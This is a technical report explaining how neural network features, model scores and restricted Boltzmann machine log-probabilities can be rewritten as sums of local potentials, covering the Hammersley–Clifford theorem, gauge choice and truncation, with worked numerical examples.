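# Rewriting Neural Network Features as Sums of Local Potentials

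## What it means to write a network's features as a sum of local potentials

A trained neural network computes many intermediate quantities. Some of these, called features, respond to recognisable properties of the input, such as a negation in a sentence or a horizontal edge in an image. Rewriting a feature as a sum of local potentials means expressing it as a sum of functions that each depend on only a few variables. The form comes from statistical physics, where it defines a family of probability distributions known as Gibbs distributions or Markov random fields. It is useful because a person can read a function of two or three yes/no variables off a small table, whereas the table for a function of a thousand would be far too large to read.

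A feature may be the output of a single neuron. But single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so much recent work takes its features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to approximate the first network's activations using a few entries from a large dictionary. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) give the usual definition in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* An encoder turns an activation vector x into z = ReLU(xW), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and each entry of z is one feature. A decoder approximates x by zD, where each row of D is a direction in the space of activations. Training minimises the squared error between x and zD plus a penalty that keeps most entries of z at zero.

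The method assumes that each concept has its own direction, but Bhalla and colleagues show that this is too simple. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, the activations for days, colours, ages and temperatures lie on curves and curved surfaces, and SAEs tend to split each of these concepts across many features. So which features go together can matter, as well as what each one responds to.

### A chain of three variables

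A small example has three variables x₁, x₂ and x₃, each equal to 0 or 1. They might record whether three words are present in a sentence, or whether three SAE features are active. The variables form a graph with an edge between x₁ and x₂ and another between x₂ and x₃, but none between x₁ and x₃. Variables that share an edge are neighbours. A clique is a single variable, or a set of variables that are all neighbours of one another, so this graph has five cliques: the three single variables and the two joined pairs.

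A potential is a function of the variables in one clique. Let the single-variable potentials be zero and the two pairs have the potentials (ln 2)·x₁x₂ and (ln 3)·x₂x₃. The log-probability of a configuration is then

ln P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (ln 2)·x₁x₂ + (ln 3)·x₂x₃ − ln Z.

| Configuration (x₁x₂x₃) | Sum of potentials | Exponential of the sum | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 000, 001, 100, 101, 010 | 0 | 1 | 1/16 each |
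| 110 | ln 2 | 2 | 2/16 |
| 011 | ln 3 | 3 | 3/16 |
| 111 | ln 2 + ln 3 | 6 | 6/16 |

The partition function Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Here it is 5 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 16. With n binary variables, the sum runs over 2ⁿ configurations, which is why *Structure Learning of Probabilistic Graphical Models* (Zhou, 2007) describes calculations that depend on Z as generally intractable.

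The order of a potential is the number of variables it depends on. Both potentials in the example have order two, so they are called pairwise, and ln 2 and ln 3 are called their couplings. The whole expression is a log-linear model, which is a weighted sum of fixed functions (here x₁x₂ and x₂x₃) minus a normalising constant. A model over two-valued variables with no potential above order two is an Ising model, and its counterpart for variables with more than two values is a Potts model.

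The vocabulary varies between fields. Carter and Calder (2026), in *Markov Random Fields*, a review of these models, point out that some authors use "clique potential" for the term in the sum and others for its exponential, while physicists reverse the sign and call it energy. "Feature" is even more ambiguous, since statisticians use it for the fixed functions in a log-linear model and some interpretability papers use it for the words of the input. In this report, "potential" means the term in the sum, and "feature" means only a quantity computed inside a network.

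Random fields have long been connected with neural networks. The Boltzmann machine, a network of binary units that switch on and off at random, is a random field. In *Markov Random Fields Can Bridge Levels of Abstraction* (1991), Cooper and Prokopowicz built a field whose most probable configuration matches the decision of a small vision network. That network counts a line as present once a weighted sum of the detected edges supporting it passes a threshold. Ising models also inspired restricted Boltzmann machines, in which connections run only between a visible and a hidden layer, as Bachtis, Aarts and Lucini (2021) note in *Quantum field theories, Markov random fields and machine learning*.

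An ordinary network's wiring diagram and weights generally can't be used directly as the graph and couplings. *On Neural Networks as Infinite Tree-Structured Probabilistic Graphical Models* (Li, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) explains why this fails even for networks of sigmoid units, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1 and look like probabilities. The random field with the same wiring generally assigns different probabilities to the outputs, because the network passes on each hidden unit's expected value as if it were the unit's actual value. The paper's construction matches the network exactly only in the limit of infinitely many copies of each hidden unit, arranged in a tree. A small set of potentials therefore has to be derived from what the network computes rather than copied from its weights.

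### The Hammersley–Clifford theorem

In the chain, no potential contains both x₁ and x₃, so they depend on each other only through x₂ and are independent once x₂ is known. For example, when x₂ = 1, x₁ = 1 has probability 8/12, or 2/3, and x₃ = 1 has probability 9/12, or 3/4. Both equal 1 with probability 6/12, which is exactly 2/3 × 3/4. When x₂ is unknown, x₁ and x₃ are dependent, since both equal 1 with probability 7/16, about 0.438, while the product of their separate probabilities is about 0.430.

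This is a case of the local Markov property, by which each variable is independent of all the others given its neighbours. A distribution with this property is a Markov random field on the graph. By the Hammersley–Clifford theorem, a distribution that gives every configuration a positive probability has this property if and only if its log-probability is a sum of potentials over the graph's cliques, minus a constant. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) concludes that interactions over cliques are the only way to build a positive model of this kind.

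One direction is easy to prove. With x₂ fixed, the sum of potentials splits into a part that contains only x₁ and a part that contains only x₃. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the probability factors into a function of x₁ and a function of x₃, which means x₁ and x₃ are independent given x₂.

For the other direction, Drémeau, Schülke and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical inference with probabilistic graphical models*, give a short proof for binary variables that also produces the potentials. Write G(A) for the log-probability of the configuration in which the variables in the set A equal 1 and all others equal 0. The potential of a set C, which acts when all its variables equal 1, has the strength

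Q(C) = the sum over all subsets A of C of (−1)^(|C| − |A|) · G(A),

where |C| is the number of variables in C. For the joined pair x₁, x₂ this is G(12) − G(1) − G(2) + G(∅), or ln(2/16) − ln(1/16) − ln(1/16) + ln(1/16) = ln 2, the coupling the example started from. For x₁ and x₃ all four terms are ln(1/16), and they cancel. The set of all three variables gives ln 6 − ln 2 − ln 3, which is also zero. The empty set gives −ln 16, the normalising constant.

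The cancellation is general. Take any set that contains two variables i and j without an edge between them. The terms of Q fall into groups of four, and each group compares two changes in log-probability: the change from switching i on while j is off, and the same change while j is on. These changes are the log-odds of i given everything else. If i is independent of j given the remaining variables, the log-odds are equal and the group sums to zero. A set that is not a clique always contains such a pair, so its potential vanishes. "Local independence" and "sum of clique potentials" are thus two descriptions of one fact, namely that switching one variable changes the log-probability by an amount that only its neighbours affect. (The potentials themselves are not unique. Starting from a reference other than all zeros gives different ones for the same distribution.)

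The theorem requires every configuration to have positive probability because Q is defined using logarithms of probabilities. If some configuration has probability zero, the terms of Q may not exist, and *Uncertainty quantification for Markov Random Fields* (2020) states that the theorem is then not valid. *John Michael Hammersley (1920-2004)*, by Grimmett and Welsh, recounts that Hammersley promised a version without this condition in a 1971 graduate course in Oxford, before he had proved it, and that John Moussouris, a student in the audience, found a counterexample. The condition is a real restriction for neural networks, since a feature that is a fixed function of other features makes some configurations impossible.

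### Three things one might rewrite

The phrase "a network's features as a sum of potentials" covers three different projects, with different variables and different means of finding the answer.

In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) treat a network's score as a function of its input and write it as a sum over subsets of words. The term for each subset depends only on which of its words are masked. In their example, "Her acting never fails to impress", each of the six words is either present or masked, which gives 64 versions, and the score is the network's raw output for "positive review" on each version. Masking "never" turns the score negative. Methods that assign a separate number to each word credit "never" and "fails" individually with positive sentiment and miss the double negative, whereas a potential on the pair expresses it directly. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026)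 uses a similar sum of AND interactions, which are active when all the words in a set are present, and OR interactions, which are active when any of them is. An internal feature's activation can replace the final score. The theorem applies even though these scores are not probabilities, because exponentiating a finite score and dividing by the total over all masks gives a strictly positive distribution.

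The object being rewritten may instead be the distribution over inputs that a generative network defines. Decelle, Navas Gómez and Seoane (2025), in *Inferring higher-order couplings with neural networks*, work mainly with restricted Boltzmann machines. Summing over the hidden units leaves a log-probability in which each hidden unit contributes one term, ln(1 + exp(its bias + its weighted input)). That term can depend on every visible unit at once, and the rewriting splits it into terms that depend on pairs, triples and so on. Their general formula covers any model that assigns a positive probability to every configuration of discrete variables. The formula is an alternating sum like Q above, averaged over a reference distribution. The partition function Z cancels, so it doesn't have to be computed.

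An investigator can query scores and input distributions by choosing any input, running the network and recording the result. With the all-zero reference, finding the coupling between two binary variables takes four runs.

The last candidate is the distribution of feature activations over a dataset. The variables are the features, and the question is which tend to be active together. Bhalla and colleagues fit an Ising model to SAE features after reducing each to "active" or "inactive". On synthetic data made from known curved surfaces, the couplings fell into blocks that matched the surfaces.

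This project usually has only sample access, meaning recorded values drawn from some distribution. An investigator can run the network on more text, but no part of the network outputs the log-probability of a pattern of activations, and many patterns may correspond to no input at all. Forcing a feature to a chosen value shows its downstream effects, but not how often the pattern occurs naturally. The alternating sum is of little direct use here because it needs the probabilities of particular complete configurations, and with hundreds of features most of those never appear in the data. The remaining option is statistical inference from samples. *Learning Markov networks with context-specific independences* (Edera, Schlüter and Bromberg, 2013) describes one such method, an algorithm that tests samples for conditional independence and builds the graph from the results.

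A coupling in recorded activations also means something different from a coupling in a score. In recorded activations, a negative coupling between a "Wednesday" feature and a "Thursday" feature may only reflect that the two rarely apply to the same word. It is not evidence that the network subtracts one from the other, and a different dataset could change the coupling without any change to the network's weights. A coupling in a score describes the network's behaviour, but on masked inputs, many of which no one would write.

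### What the rewriting is hoped to give

Writing a feature as a sum of local potentials is meant to replace an opaque function with a finite list of small parts that a person can read one at a time. The sum is easier to read only if enough potentials are zero or small enough to drop. Every function of n binary variables has an expansion with up to 2ⁿ terms, so for 20 variables the full list can have 1,048,576 entries and be no easier to read than the original. If no potential has order above two, 211 entries are enough, counting the constant. There is some reason to expect such simplification in practice, since Kang and colleagues, who work with inputs of up to about 1,000 pieces, report that the important interactions usually involve fewer than five pieces.

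Reading the potentials one at a time can mislead, even when the list is short. Edera and colleagues study context-specific independence, where two variables interact under one value of a third variable and are independent under the other. Suppose x₁ and x₂ have a coupling w when x₃ = 0 and none when x₃ = 1. In products of variables, this becomes two potentials, w·x₁x₂ and −w·x₁x₂x₃. Someone who reads only the first will conclude that x₁ and x₂ always interact. The reader has to add the two potentials to see that the interaction disappears when x₃ = 1. The graph alone doesn't show this, because it simply joins all three variables.

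### Two meanings of "faithful"

In interpretability research, an explanation is faithful if it predicts what the network does. Kang and colleagues measure this with R² = 1 − ‖f̂ − f‖² / ‖f − f̄‖², where f is the network's score, f̂ is the score rebuilt from the potentials and f̄ is the average score. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the prediction is no better than always guessing the average. They estimate R² on 10,000 random maskings of each input, because an explanation could fit ordinary inputs well and still be wrong once someone intervenes. *ProxySPEX* (2025) also treats faithfulness as how well the substitute predicts the model's output. From here on, "faithful" without qualification means that the explanation predicts the network's behaviour, including when someone changes its inputs or features.

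Statisticians also use "faithful" for a relation between a distribution and a graph. Carter and Calder require the independences in a Markov random field to be exactly those that its graph implies, though they note that some texts use a weaker requirement. Edera and colleagues make a similar assumption, which they call "graph-isomorph", when they state the conditions under which independence tests recover the correct structure. We call a distribution graph-faithful if it has no independences beyond those its graph implies.

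A sum of local potentials can reproduce every log-probability exactly even when the distribution is not graph-faithful. Suppose three variables take the values −1 and +1, with ln P = w·s₁s₂s₃ − ln Z and w not zero. The single potential joins all three variables, so the graph is a triangle, which implies no independence. Yet any two of the variables are exactly independent when the third is ignored, so the distribution is not graph-faithful, and a search for correlated pairs would find none.

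## Expanding a feature exactly and choosing a gauge

The alternating sum Q from the proof of the Hammersley–Clifford theorem applies to any function of finitely many discrete variables, and its reference can be any input, not only all zeros. Let f be such a function of n variables, and choose one input r as the reference. For a set K of variables, let f_K be the value of f when the variables in K take their actual values and all the others take their values in r. The potential on a set S is

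φ_S = the sum over all subsets K of S of (−1)^(|S| − |K|) · f_K.

For the empty set this is f(r), the output on the reference input. For x₁ alone it is f₁ − f(r), the effect of changing only x₁. For the pair x₁, x₂ it is f₁₂ − f₁ − f₂ + f(r), the effect of changing both variables minus the sum of their separate effects. This pattern of adding and subtracting overlaps is called inclusion–exclusion.

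The potentials of all the sets add up to f exactly. Each f_K appears in this sum once for every set S that contains K, with a plus sign if S has an even number of variables outside K and a minus sign if it has an odd number. If K omits any variable, exactly half of these sets give a plus sign, so the copies of f_K cancel. Only the term where K contains all n variables remains, and that term is f(x). This holds for any f with finite values.

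The choice of reference determines the potentials. Each one is zero whenever any of its variables is at its reference value, because the terms with and without that variable in K then cancel. No other expansion of f has this property. When every variable is at its reference value, all potentials but the constant vanish, so the constant must be f(r). If only x₁ differs from its reference value, only the constant and the potential on x₁ can be nonzero, which determines the potential on x₁. The same argument determines the potentials on pairs, then triples, and so on. The reference is therefore the only choice left if f is known completely. Having only samples of f adds further uncertainty.

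With n binary variables, there are as many potentials as f has values, so the exact expansion is only a change of coordinates. But the low-order potentials take little compute, because a potential of order k needs 2ᵏ runs of the network, however large n is. These runs overlap, so for 20 binary variables, all 211 potentials up to order two take 211 runs in total.

Potentials of order above two are harder to interpret. Beentjes and Khamseh (2020), in *Higher-order interactions in statistical physics and machine learning*, use the same sums with an all-zero reference and interpret a third-order potential as the change in the coupling between two variables when the third switches on. The change is the same whichever of the three variables is switched. Their definition, which they call model-independent, assumes no parametric model but still depends on taking zero as the reference.

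*Interpretable Neural Networks Based Classifiers for Categorical Inputs* (Zamuner and De Los Rios, 2021) derives the same expansion from the Taylor series of a layer's output. This series normally has infinitely many terms. But if every input is 0 or 1, then x² = x, so all higher powers of x reduce to x and the series becomes a polynomial in which each variable appears at most once per term. This holds for any layer of the network. The paper proposes computing the coefficients either by running the network on artificial inputs, which is inclusion–exclusion, or by differentiating the output at the all-zero input. Differentiating can give the wrong coefficients because it misses what the higher powers contribute. For example, x² has slope zero at x = 0, but on bits it equals x, whose coefficient is 1.

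### Gauge freedom

A function has many expansions besides the ones with a single reference input. *Gaugefixer* (Martí-Gómez, McCandlish and Kinney, 2026) gives the smallest example. The paper is about software for models that predict the activity of a DNA, RNA or protein sequence from its letters. In the example, the sequence is a single letter, A or B, with f(A) = 0 and f(B) = 2. A model with a constant and one number for each letter has three parameters but only two values to match. The parameters (0, 0, 2), (1, −1, 1) and (2, −2, 0) all give this function, as does (z, −z, 2 − z) for any z.

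In physics, a gauge transformation changes the parameters without changing the function, and a gauge is a convention that selects one set of parameters. In the one-letter example, (0, 0, 2) uses A as the reference and (2, −2, 0) uses B. In (1, −1, 1), the constant is the average of f, and the numbers for the two letters sum to zero.

The freedom grows quickly with the number of variables. If each potential on three bits is a full table, with one entry for the constant, two for each single bit, four for each pair and eight for the triple, the model has 27 parameters for eight values of f. In *Symmetry, gauge freedoms, and the interpretability of sequence-function relationships*, Posfai, McCandlish and Kinney (2025) trace the redundancy to the symmetry of relabeling the letters at each position separately, and use this symmetry to count the independent freedoms.

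The averaged alternating sum of Decelle and colleagues covers both kinds of convention in the one-letter example. For a model that assigns probability P to each configuration, and any reference distribution G, the potential on S is

J_S = the sum over all subsets K of S of (−1)^(|S| − |K|) · E[ln P(u with the variables in K set to their actual values)],

where E is the average over configurations u drawn from G. In words: draw a configuration from G, overwrite the variables in K, read off the log-probability, and average over many draws. For a feature, f takes the place of ln P.

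Averaging is linear, so J_S is the one-reference potential φ_S averaged over references drawn from G. Every one-reference expansion adds up to the original function, so their average does too. This is a short way to show that the formula is exact, up to a constant, for any G, a theorem that Decelle and colleagues prove by induction.

If G puts all its weight on a single configuration, the result is the lattice-gas gauge, which is the inclusion–exclusion expansion above. Biologists call it the wild-type gauge because their reference is usually the sequence found in nature. If G is uniform over all configurations, the result is the zero-sum gauge, also known as the Ising gauge. It is called zero-sum because summing a potential over all the values of any one of its variables gives zero. More generally, Decelle and colleagues show that if G draws each variable independently, the G-weighted average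 of a potential over any one of its variables is zero.

People often choose a gauge without noticing. Writing a model in products of 0/1 variables, such as x₁x₂, uses the lattice-gas gauge with reference zero, while using −1/+1 variables instead gives the zero-sum gauge. The chain in the previous section had a coupling of ln 2 between x₁ and x₂. Substituting s = 2x − 1 turns (ln 2)·x₁x₂ into (ln 2)/4 · (1 + s₁ + s₂ + s₁s₂). The coupling shrinks to a quarter of its size and new single-variable potentials appear, but every probability stays the same.

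The zero-sum gauge requires far more computation than the lattice-gas gauge because it averages over every configuration. Decelle and colleagues call this average intractable for even moderately large systems, so in practice one has to sample or approximate it.

### The three-bit example

A neuron that computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) on three bits outputs 1 when all three bits are on and 0 otherwise.

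With 000 as the reference, every potential up to order two is zero because the neuron outputs zero unless all three bits are 1. The function is therefore the single third-order potential x₁x₂x₃.

With 111 as the reference, it is natural to write yᵢ = 1 − xᵢ, which equals 1 when bit i is off. The function becomes (1 − y₁)(1 − y₂)(1 − y₃), and multiplying out gives

1 − (y₁ + y₂ + y₃) + (y₁y₂ + y₁y₃ + y₂y₃) − y₁y₂y₃.

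Now there are eight terms, all of size 1, at every order from zero to three.

For the zero-sum gauge, write xᵢ = (1 + sᵢ)/2 with sᵢ equal to −1 or +1. The function is then

(1/8)·(1 + s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₁s₂ + s₁s₃ + s₂s₃ + s₁s₂s₃),

which has eight terms of size 1/8.

All three expansions are exact, so their predictions differ only after truncation, which means dropping every potential above a chosen order. The table shows what remains without the third-order term.

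| Input | True output | Reference 000 | Reference 111 | Zero-sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 111 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 7/8 |
| 110, 101, 011 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 |
| 100, 010, 001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/8 |
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/8 |

With either 000 or 111 as the reference, the truncated model is right on seven of the eight inputs. With reference 000, it misses 111, the only input on which the neuron fires, and with reference 111, it wrongly fires on 000. In the zero-sum gauge, it is off by 1/8 on every input, but a threshold at 1/2 still separates 111 from the rest.

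The mean squared error over the eight inputs is 1/8 for either single-reference truncation and 1/64 for the zero-sum truncation. The output has variance 7/64, and in the zero-sum gauge each of the seven non-constant terms contributes 1/64 of it. Dropping one term therefore keeps 6/7 of the variance, so R² is about 0.86. For both single-reference truncations R² is −1/7, which is worse than always predicting the average output.

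No gauge is sparsest for every function, so the zero-sum gauge isn't always the most readable. It replaced one potential, "all three bits are on", with eight. But the parity function s₁s₂s₃ has only one term in the zero-sum gauge and eight with reference 000. A network may well contain features of both kinds.

### The zero-sum gauge as a least-squares fit

The zero-sum truncation has a small error because any two different potentials in this gauge are uncorrelated when all inputs are equally likely. At least one variable belongs to only one of the two potentials. Averaging their product over that variable gives zero, because the potential that contains it averages to zero while the other stays constant.

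Among approximations of f that use potentials of order two or less, the one with the smallest mean squared error over all inputs, weighted equally, keeps the zero-sum potentials of those orders unchanged. Any such approximation is uncorrelated with the higher-order part of f and can't cancel any of it, so the error is smallest when the approximation matches the low-order part exactly. *Interpretable pairwise distillations for generative protein sequence models* (Feinauer, Meynard-Piganeau and Lucibello, 2022) proves this for pairwise models.

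This also lets us estimate the potentials by sampling. The constant is the average output over random inputs. The potential for x₁ = 1 is the average output with x₁ held at 1, minus the constant. The potential for x₁ = x₂ = 1 is the average with both held at 1, minus the two single-variable potentials and the constant. In the three-bit example, the average is 1/2 with both bits held, 1/4 with one held and 1/8 with none held. The single-variable potentials are therefore 1/8 each, and the pair potential is 1/2 − 1/8 − 1/8 − 1/8 = 1/8, as before.

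The uniform distribution often describes the relevant inputs poorly, but the same reasoning works for any reference distribution that draws the variables independently, with errors weighted by that distribution. If each of the three bits is on with probability p, the third-order potential accounts for a share (1 − p)³/(1 − p³) of the variance. This share is 1/7 at p = 1/2, 73% at p = 0.1, and 0.4% at p = 0.9. A pairwise approximation of this neuron therefore works very well when the bits are usually on but poorly when they are usually off. This matters for SAE features because most of them are inactive on any given input.

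Variables in real inputs are also correlated, and then the least-squares fit and the averaging formula give different results. Take f = x₁x₂ and a distribution that produces 00 half the time and 11 the other half. A least-squares fit with single-variable potentials is perfect, since f = x₁ on both inputs. The formula of Decelle and colleagues, with this distribution as G and the pair potential dropped, is off by 1/2 on both, because it overwrites one variable at a time and so evaluates f on 10 and 01, which the distribution never produces. Feinauer and colleagues use least squares for correlated inputs. They fit by gradient descent, because no simple averaging formula is available, and describe the result as the pairwise part in a different gauge.

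The better route depends on the purpose. A least-squares fit on natural inputs may predict well on such inputs but be of little use for predicting what happens when someone intervenes on a single variable. I expect an auditor would need both routes, and would have to state which one a given coupling came from.

### What a single potential means

The size, the sign and even the presence of a potential can change with the gauge. Take f = x₁x₂(1 − 2x₃), which is +1 when x₁ and x₂ are on and x₃ is off, −1 when all three are on, and 0 otherwise. The coupling between x₁ and x₂ is +1 with reference 000 and −1 with reference 001. In the zero-sum gauge, x₁ and x₂ have no pair potential, because the formula averages over x₃ and the two values cancel. All three results are correct, but the first describes how x₁ and x₂ interact when x₃ is off, the second when x₃ is on, and the third on average over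 x₃.

The most detailed advice on this problem comes from biology. In *Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships*, Posfai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) recommend fixing a gauge before interpreting any parameter. They favour what they call hierarchical gauges, in which the reference distribution draws each position independently. Each parameter in these gauges is the average effect of putting particular letters at particular positions, beyond what the lower-order terms predict, when the remaining positions are drawn from the reference distribution.

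Posfai and colleagues' main example is GB1, a protein domain that binds antibodies. They fitted a pairwise model to earlier binding measurements of nearly all 160,000 variants at four positions (R² = 0.82). The model has 2,481 parameters, and by their counting rule, 238 independent directions in parameter space change no prediction. In the zero-sum gauge, the natural protein scores 4.47 above the average variant on a log₂ scale, with 2.32 coming from single-position parameters and 2.15 from pairs. Pairs therefore appear to account for almost half of the natural protein's advantage. If the natural protein is the reference instead, its own pair potentials are all zero by construction, so the contribution attributed to interactions depends on what the protein is compared with.

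Interpreting the sign of a coupling takes the same care. Posfai and colleagues also used a reference distribution restricted to one group of strongly binding variants. Under this distribution, changing position 41 lowered the score by 3.39 on average and changing position 54 lowered it by 3.75, while the couplings between these changes averaged +2.85. The coupling is positive because either change alone nearly destroys binding and the other can then do little more damage, not because the two changes help binding.

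They then tested how the choice of gauge affects a truncated model. They wrote the pairwise model in four gauges, one uniform and three centred on different groups of strong binders, and dropped all the pair potentials from each. On sequences from each of the four distributions, the truncated model was most accurate when its gauge used that distribution. For a network, this suggests choosing a reference distribution that matches the inputs under investigation, and not trusting the truncated model on inputs far from those.

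Fitting a model with a penalty on squared parameters also selects a gauge, but usually not a convenient one. The standard penalty leads to the Euclidean gauge. When Posfai and colleagues examined a simulated three-bit function in that gauge, parameters of all orders were about equally spread out. The penalty also changes the model's predictions, which gauge fixing never does. Martí-Gómez and colleagues therefore advise fitting the model first and then converting it to the desired gauge. Their software converts models with millions of parameters in seconds on a laptop. It can also convert a deep network, but only after the network has been run on every possible input. That was feasible for their data on nine-letter RNA sequences, of which there are 262,144. It would also be feasible for 20 binary variables, but not for 1,000.

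Zamuner and De Los Rios avoided the full computation by using an approximation. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, computed its potentials up to order two, and converted only those to the zero-sum gauge, ignoring contributions from higher orders. The second-order model classified 90.8% of test images correctly, compared with 91.4% for the full network and 72.5% for the first-order model. Truncating at order two therefore preserves most of the network's decisions on this task. The individual coefficients are less reliable because they are not exactly the zero-sum ones.

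### What does not depend on the gauge

A function's outputs are the same in every gauge, and so is anything computed from them alone. This includes the effect of switching x₁ in a stated context, and the double difference f₁₂ − f₁ − f₂ + f(r) if the values of the other variables are stated. Posfai and colleagues point out that in a model with only single-variable potentials, the difference between two parameters of the same variable also doesn't depend on the gauge. This fails once the model has pair potentials, because a gauge transformation can then move part of a pair potential into the single-variable ones.

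Changing the gauge doesn't change the alternating sum over the table of a highest-order potential, because the model has no higher-order potentials to exchange terms with. In the three-bit example, this sum is 1 in every gauge. The table has one nonzero entry of size 1 with a single reference, and eight entries of size 1/8 in the zero-sum gauge.

The graph is also the same for every gauge that comes from the averaging formula. If no potential in one such expansion contains both x₁ and x₂, then switching x₁ has the same effect whatever the value of x₂. The cancellation behind the Hammersley–Clifford theorem then removes every potential containing both variables, for every choice of reference. Other conventions can hide the structure completely. Feinauer and colleagues note that one can always put the whole function into a single potential of order n and set the rest to zero.

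A classifier has one more freedom, which does not come from the expansion. Its probabilities depend only on the differences between the classes' raw scores, so adding the same function of the input to every score changes each class's potentials but not the probabilities. Expanding the difference between two classes' scores removes this ambiguity.

The graph is invariant to the choice of gauge only if the potentials we drop are exactly zero. In a trained network, many potentials will be small but nonzero, and the gauge determines which are small enough to drop.

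## Extracting potentials from generative networks

A generative network assigns a probability to every possible input, so researchers can expand its log-probability in potentials like any other function. For a restricted Boltzmann machine, a formula gives the potentials from the weights. For most other networks, researchers have to query the network many times and fit a simpler model to the results. Much of this research uses protein sequences, because biologists already fit pairwise models to them and can check the couplings against known protein structures.

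### The potentials of one hidden unit

In a standard restricted Boltzmann machine, every unit is 0 or 1, and the visible units hold the data. Each hidden unit adds ln(1 + exp(c + w·v)) to the log-probability of the visible units, where c is its bias and w·v is the weighted sum of the visible units. The 1 comes from the case where the hidden unit is off, and the exponential from the case where it is on. Each contribution is added to the others, so we can expand each one separately.

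Take three visible units, each connected to the hidden unit with weight 2, and a bias of −5.

| Visible units that are on | c + w·v | ln(1 + exp(c + w·v)) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −5 | 0.007 |
| 1 | −3 | 0.049 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.313 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.313 |

With all zeros as the reference, each single-variable potential is 0.049 − 0.007, or about 0.04. Each pair potential is 0.313 − 2 × 0.049 + 0.007, or about 0.22. The triple potential is 1.313 − 3 × 0.313 + 3 × 0.049 − 0.007, or about 0.51. So this hidden unit acts mainly as a potential on the triple.

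This happens because the bias keeps the total input negative unless all three visible units are on. With a bias of +5, the hidden unit would almost always be on, so ln(1 + exp(x)) would be close to x and the pair potentials would shrink to about 0.005. Strong high-order potentials come from hidden units that have large weights but are usually off.

The potentials also depend on the gauge here. In the zero-sum gauge, the same hidden unit has potentials of about 0.20, 0.12 and 0.06 at orders one, two and three, and the third-order potential accounts for only 2.5% of the variance over the eight inputs.

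### Which hidden units keep the order low

*Restricted Boltzmann Machines as Models of Interacting Variables* (Bulso and Roudi, 2021) derives the potentials for any type of hidden unit. The formula is the same alternating sum, with ln(1 + exp(x)) replaced by a function K(x) that depends on how the hidden unit's values are distributed. It then examines when the expansion stops at a finite order.

If K is a polynomial of degree two, no product contains more than two visible units, and the model is pairwise. Marcinkiewicz proved in 1939 that K cannot be a polynomial of higher degree. For general weights, the model is therefore either pairwise or has potentials of every order. The pairwise case requires hidden units with Gaussian values, whose average response is a linear function of their input. The coupling between two visible units is then the product of their weights to a hidden unit, summed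 over all hidden units.

Particular weights can still limit the order. A set of visible units can have a potential only if some hidden unit connects to all of them, so the order cannot exceed the largest number of connections that any hidden unit has. This suggests training networks with few connections. *Diluting Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (Díaz-Faloh and Mulet, 2025) removed a random 80% of the weights before training on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. The networks still generated good digits, but each hidden unit kept about 157 connections on average, so the limit on the order was still far too high to help a reader.

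Removing weights from networks trained with all of them did more damage. The generated digits were already less varied when 20–30% of the weights were gone, and image quality collapsed at roughly half. Retraining did not fully repair the damage, so someone who wants low-order potentials would do better to impose the restriction from the start.

Small weights also favour low-order potentials, because each hidden unit's contribution to a potential of order s is then roughly proportional to the product of s weights, which shrinks quickly as s grows. In networks trained on MNIST, Bulso and Roudi found that the typical strength of a potential fell by a roughly constant factor with each step from order one to order three, the highest they measured. They concluded that these networks are essentially low-order models. They also point out that errors in the weights multiply. If each weight is uncertain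 by 10%, potentials above about order seven are not worth interpreting.

Small potentials can still matter when there are many of them. In the MNIST networks, a typical triple potential was about a thirtieth the size of a typical pair potential, but 784 pixels form about 80 million triples and only 307,000 pairs. In *Inferring effective couplings with restricted Boltzmann machines*, Decelle, Furtlehner and colleagues (2024) trained a purely pairwise model on the same digits. That model struggled to produce distinct digits, while a restricted Boltzmann machine with a similar number of parameters generated recognisable ones. Higher-order potentials therefore seem to make a visible difference on MNIST.

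### A good fit with the wrong potentials

The 2021 results describe what a trained network contains, but not whether the network matches the process that produced the data. Di Sarra and Roudi (2026), in *Activation Functions, Statistics and Learning of Higher-Order Interactions in Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, tested this on distributions with known potentials. In one test, the target distribution had three variables and a single potential, which coupled all three with a strength of about 1. They trained networks with four hidden units on the exact probabilities, so there was no sampling noise.

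For every activation function tested, the trained network had sizeable single-variable potentials and almost no interactions. The networks had learned almost nothing about the triple, even though the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the learned and target distributions was only about 2% of the target's entropy. For a coupling of exactly 1, the best model without any interactions has a divergence of 1.9%.

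Weights that reproduce the triple exist. Di Sarra and Roudi suggest that training did not reach them because they are rare among networks with small weights, nearly all of which have potentials that weaken as their order increases. The training runs also started from very small weights, so longer training might have changed the result.

Exponential hidden units, which take the values 0, 1, 2 and so on, behave differently. Each adds a term to the potential of a set of visible units. The term is exp(−c) times the product of (exp(w) − 1) over the set, where c is a threshold and w is the weight to each visible unit. If all the weights exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, every factor is above 1 and the potentials grow with order. When di Sarra and Roudi started training from larger weights, exponential units recovered a strong three-way interaction much better than the other nonlinear types. All these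 experiments used three visible units or slightly more, and the interaction strengths are coefficients of products of 0/1 variables. Potentials can grow with order in that gauge and shrink in the zero-sum gauge, as the worked example shows.

### Computing zero-sum potentials with a Gaussian approximation

Expansions in 0/1 variables are easy to compute, but their potentials are hard to estimate accurately. Decelle, Furtlehner and colleagues found that earlier formulas of this kind recovered known couplings very poorly from trained networks, even with many training samples. A triple potential in 0/1 variables changes the log-probability only when all three variables are on. A network can therefore acquire strong high-order potentials that the data don't support and still fit the data almost as well. With −1/+1 variables, every potential affects every configuration, so the data constrain the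 potentials better.

The zero-sum gauge requires an average over all configurations. This average is manageable in a restricted Boltzmann machine because each hidden unit's contribution depends on the visible units only through their weighted sum. To find a pair potential, one fixes two visible units and lets the others vary at random. The others add many independent terms to the sum, so by the central limit theorem their total is approximately Gaussian. The average then becomes an integral over a single variable, which Decelle and colleagues report can be evaluated with about 20 points. Their 2025 work extends the method from binary variables to variables with any number of values.

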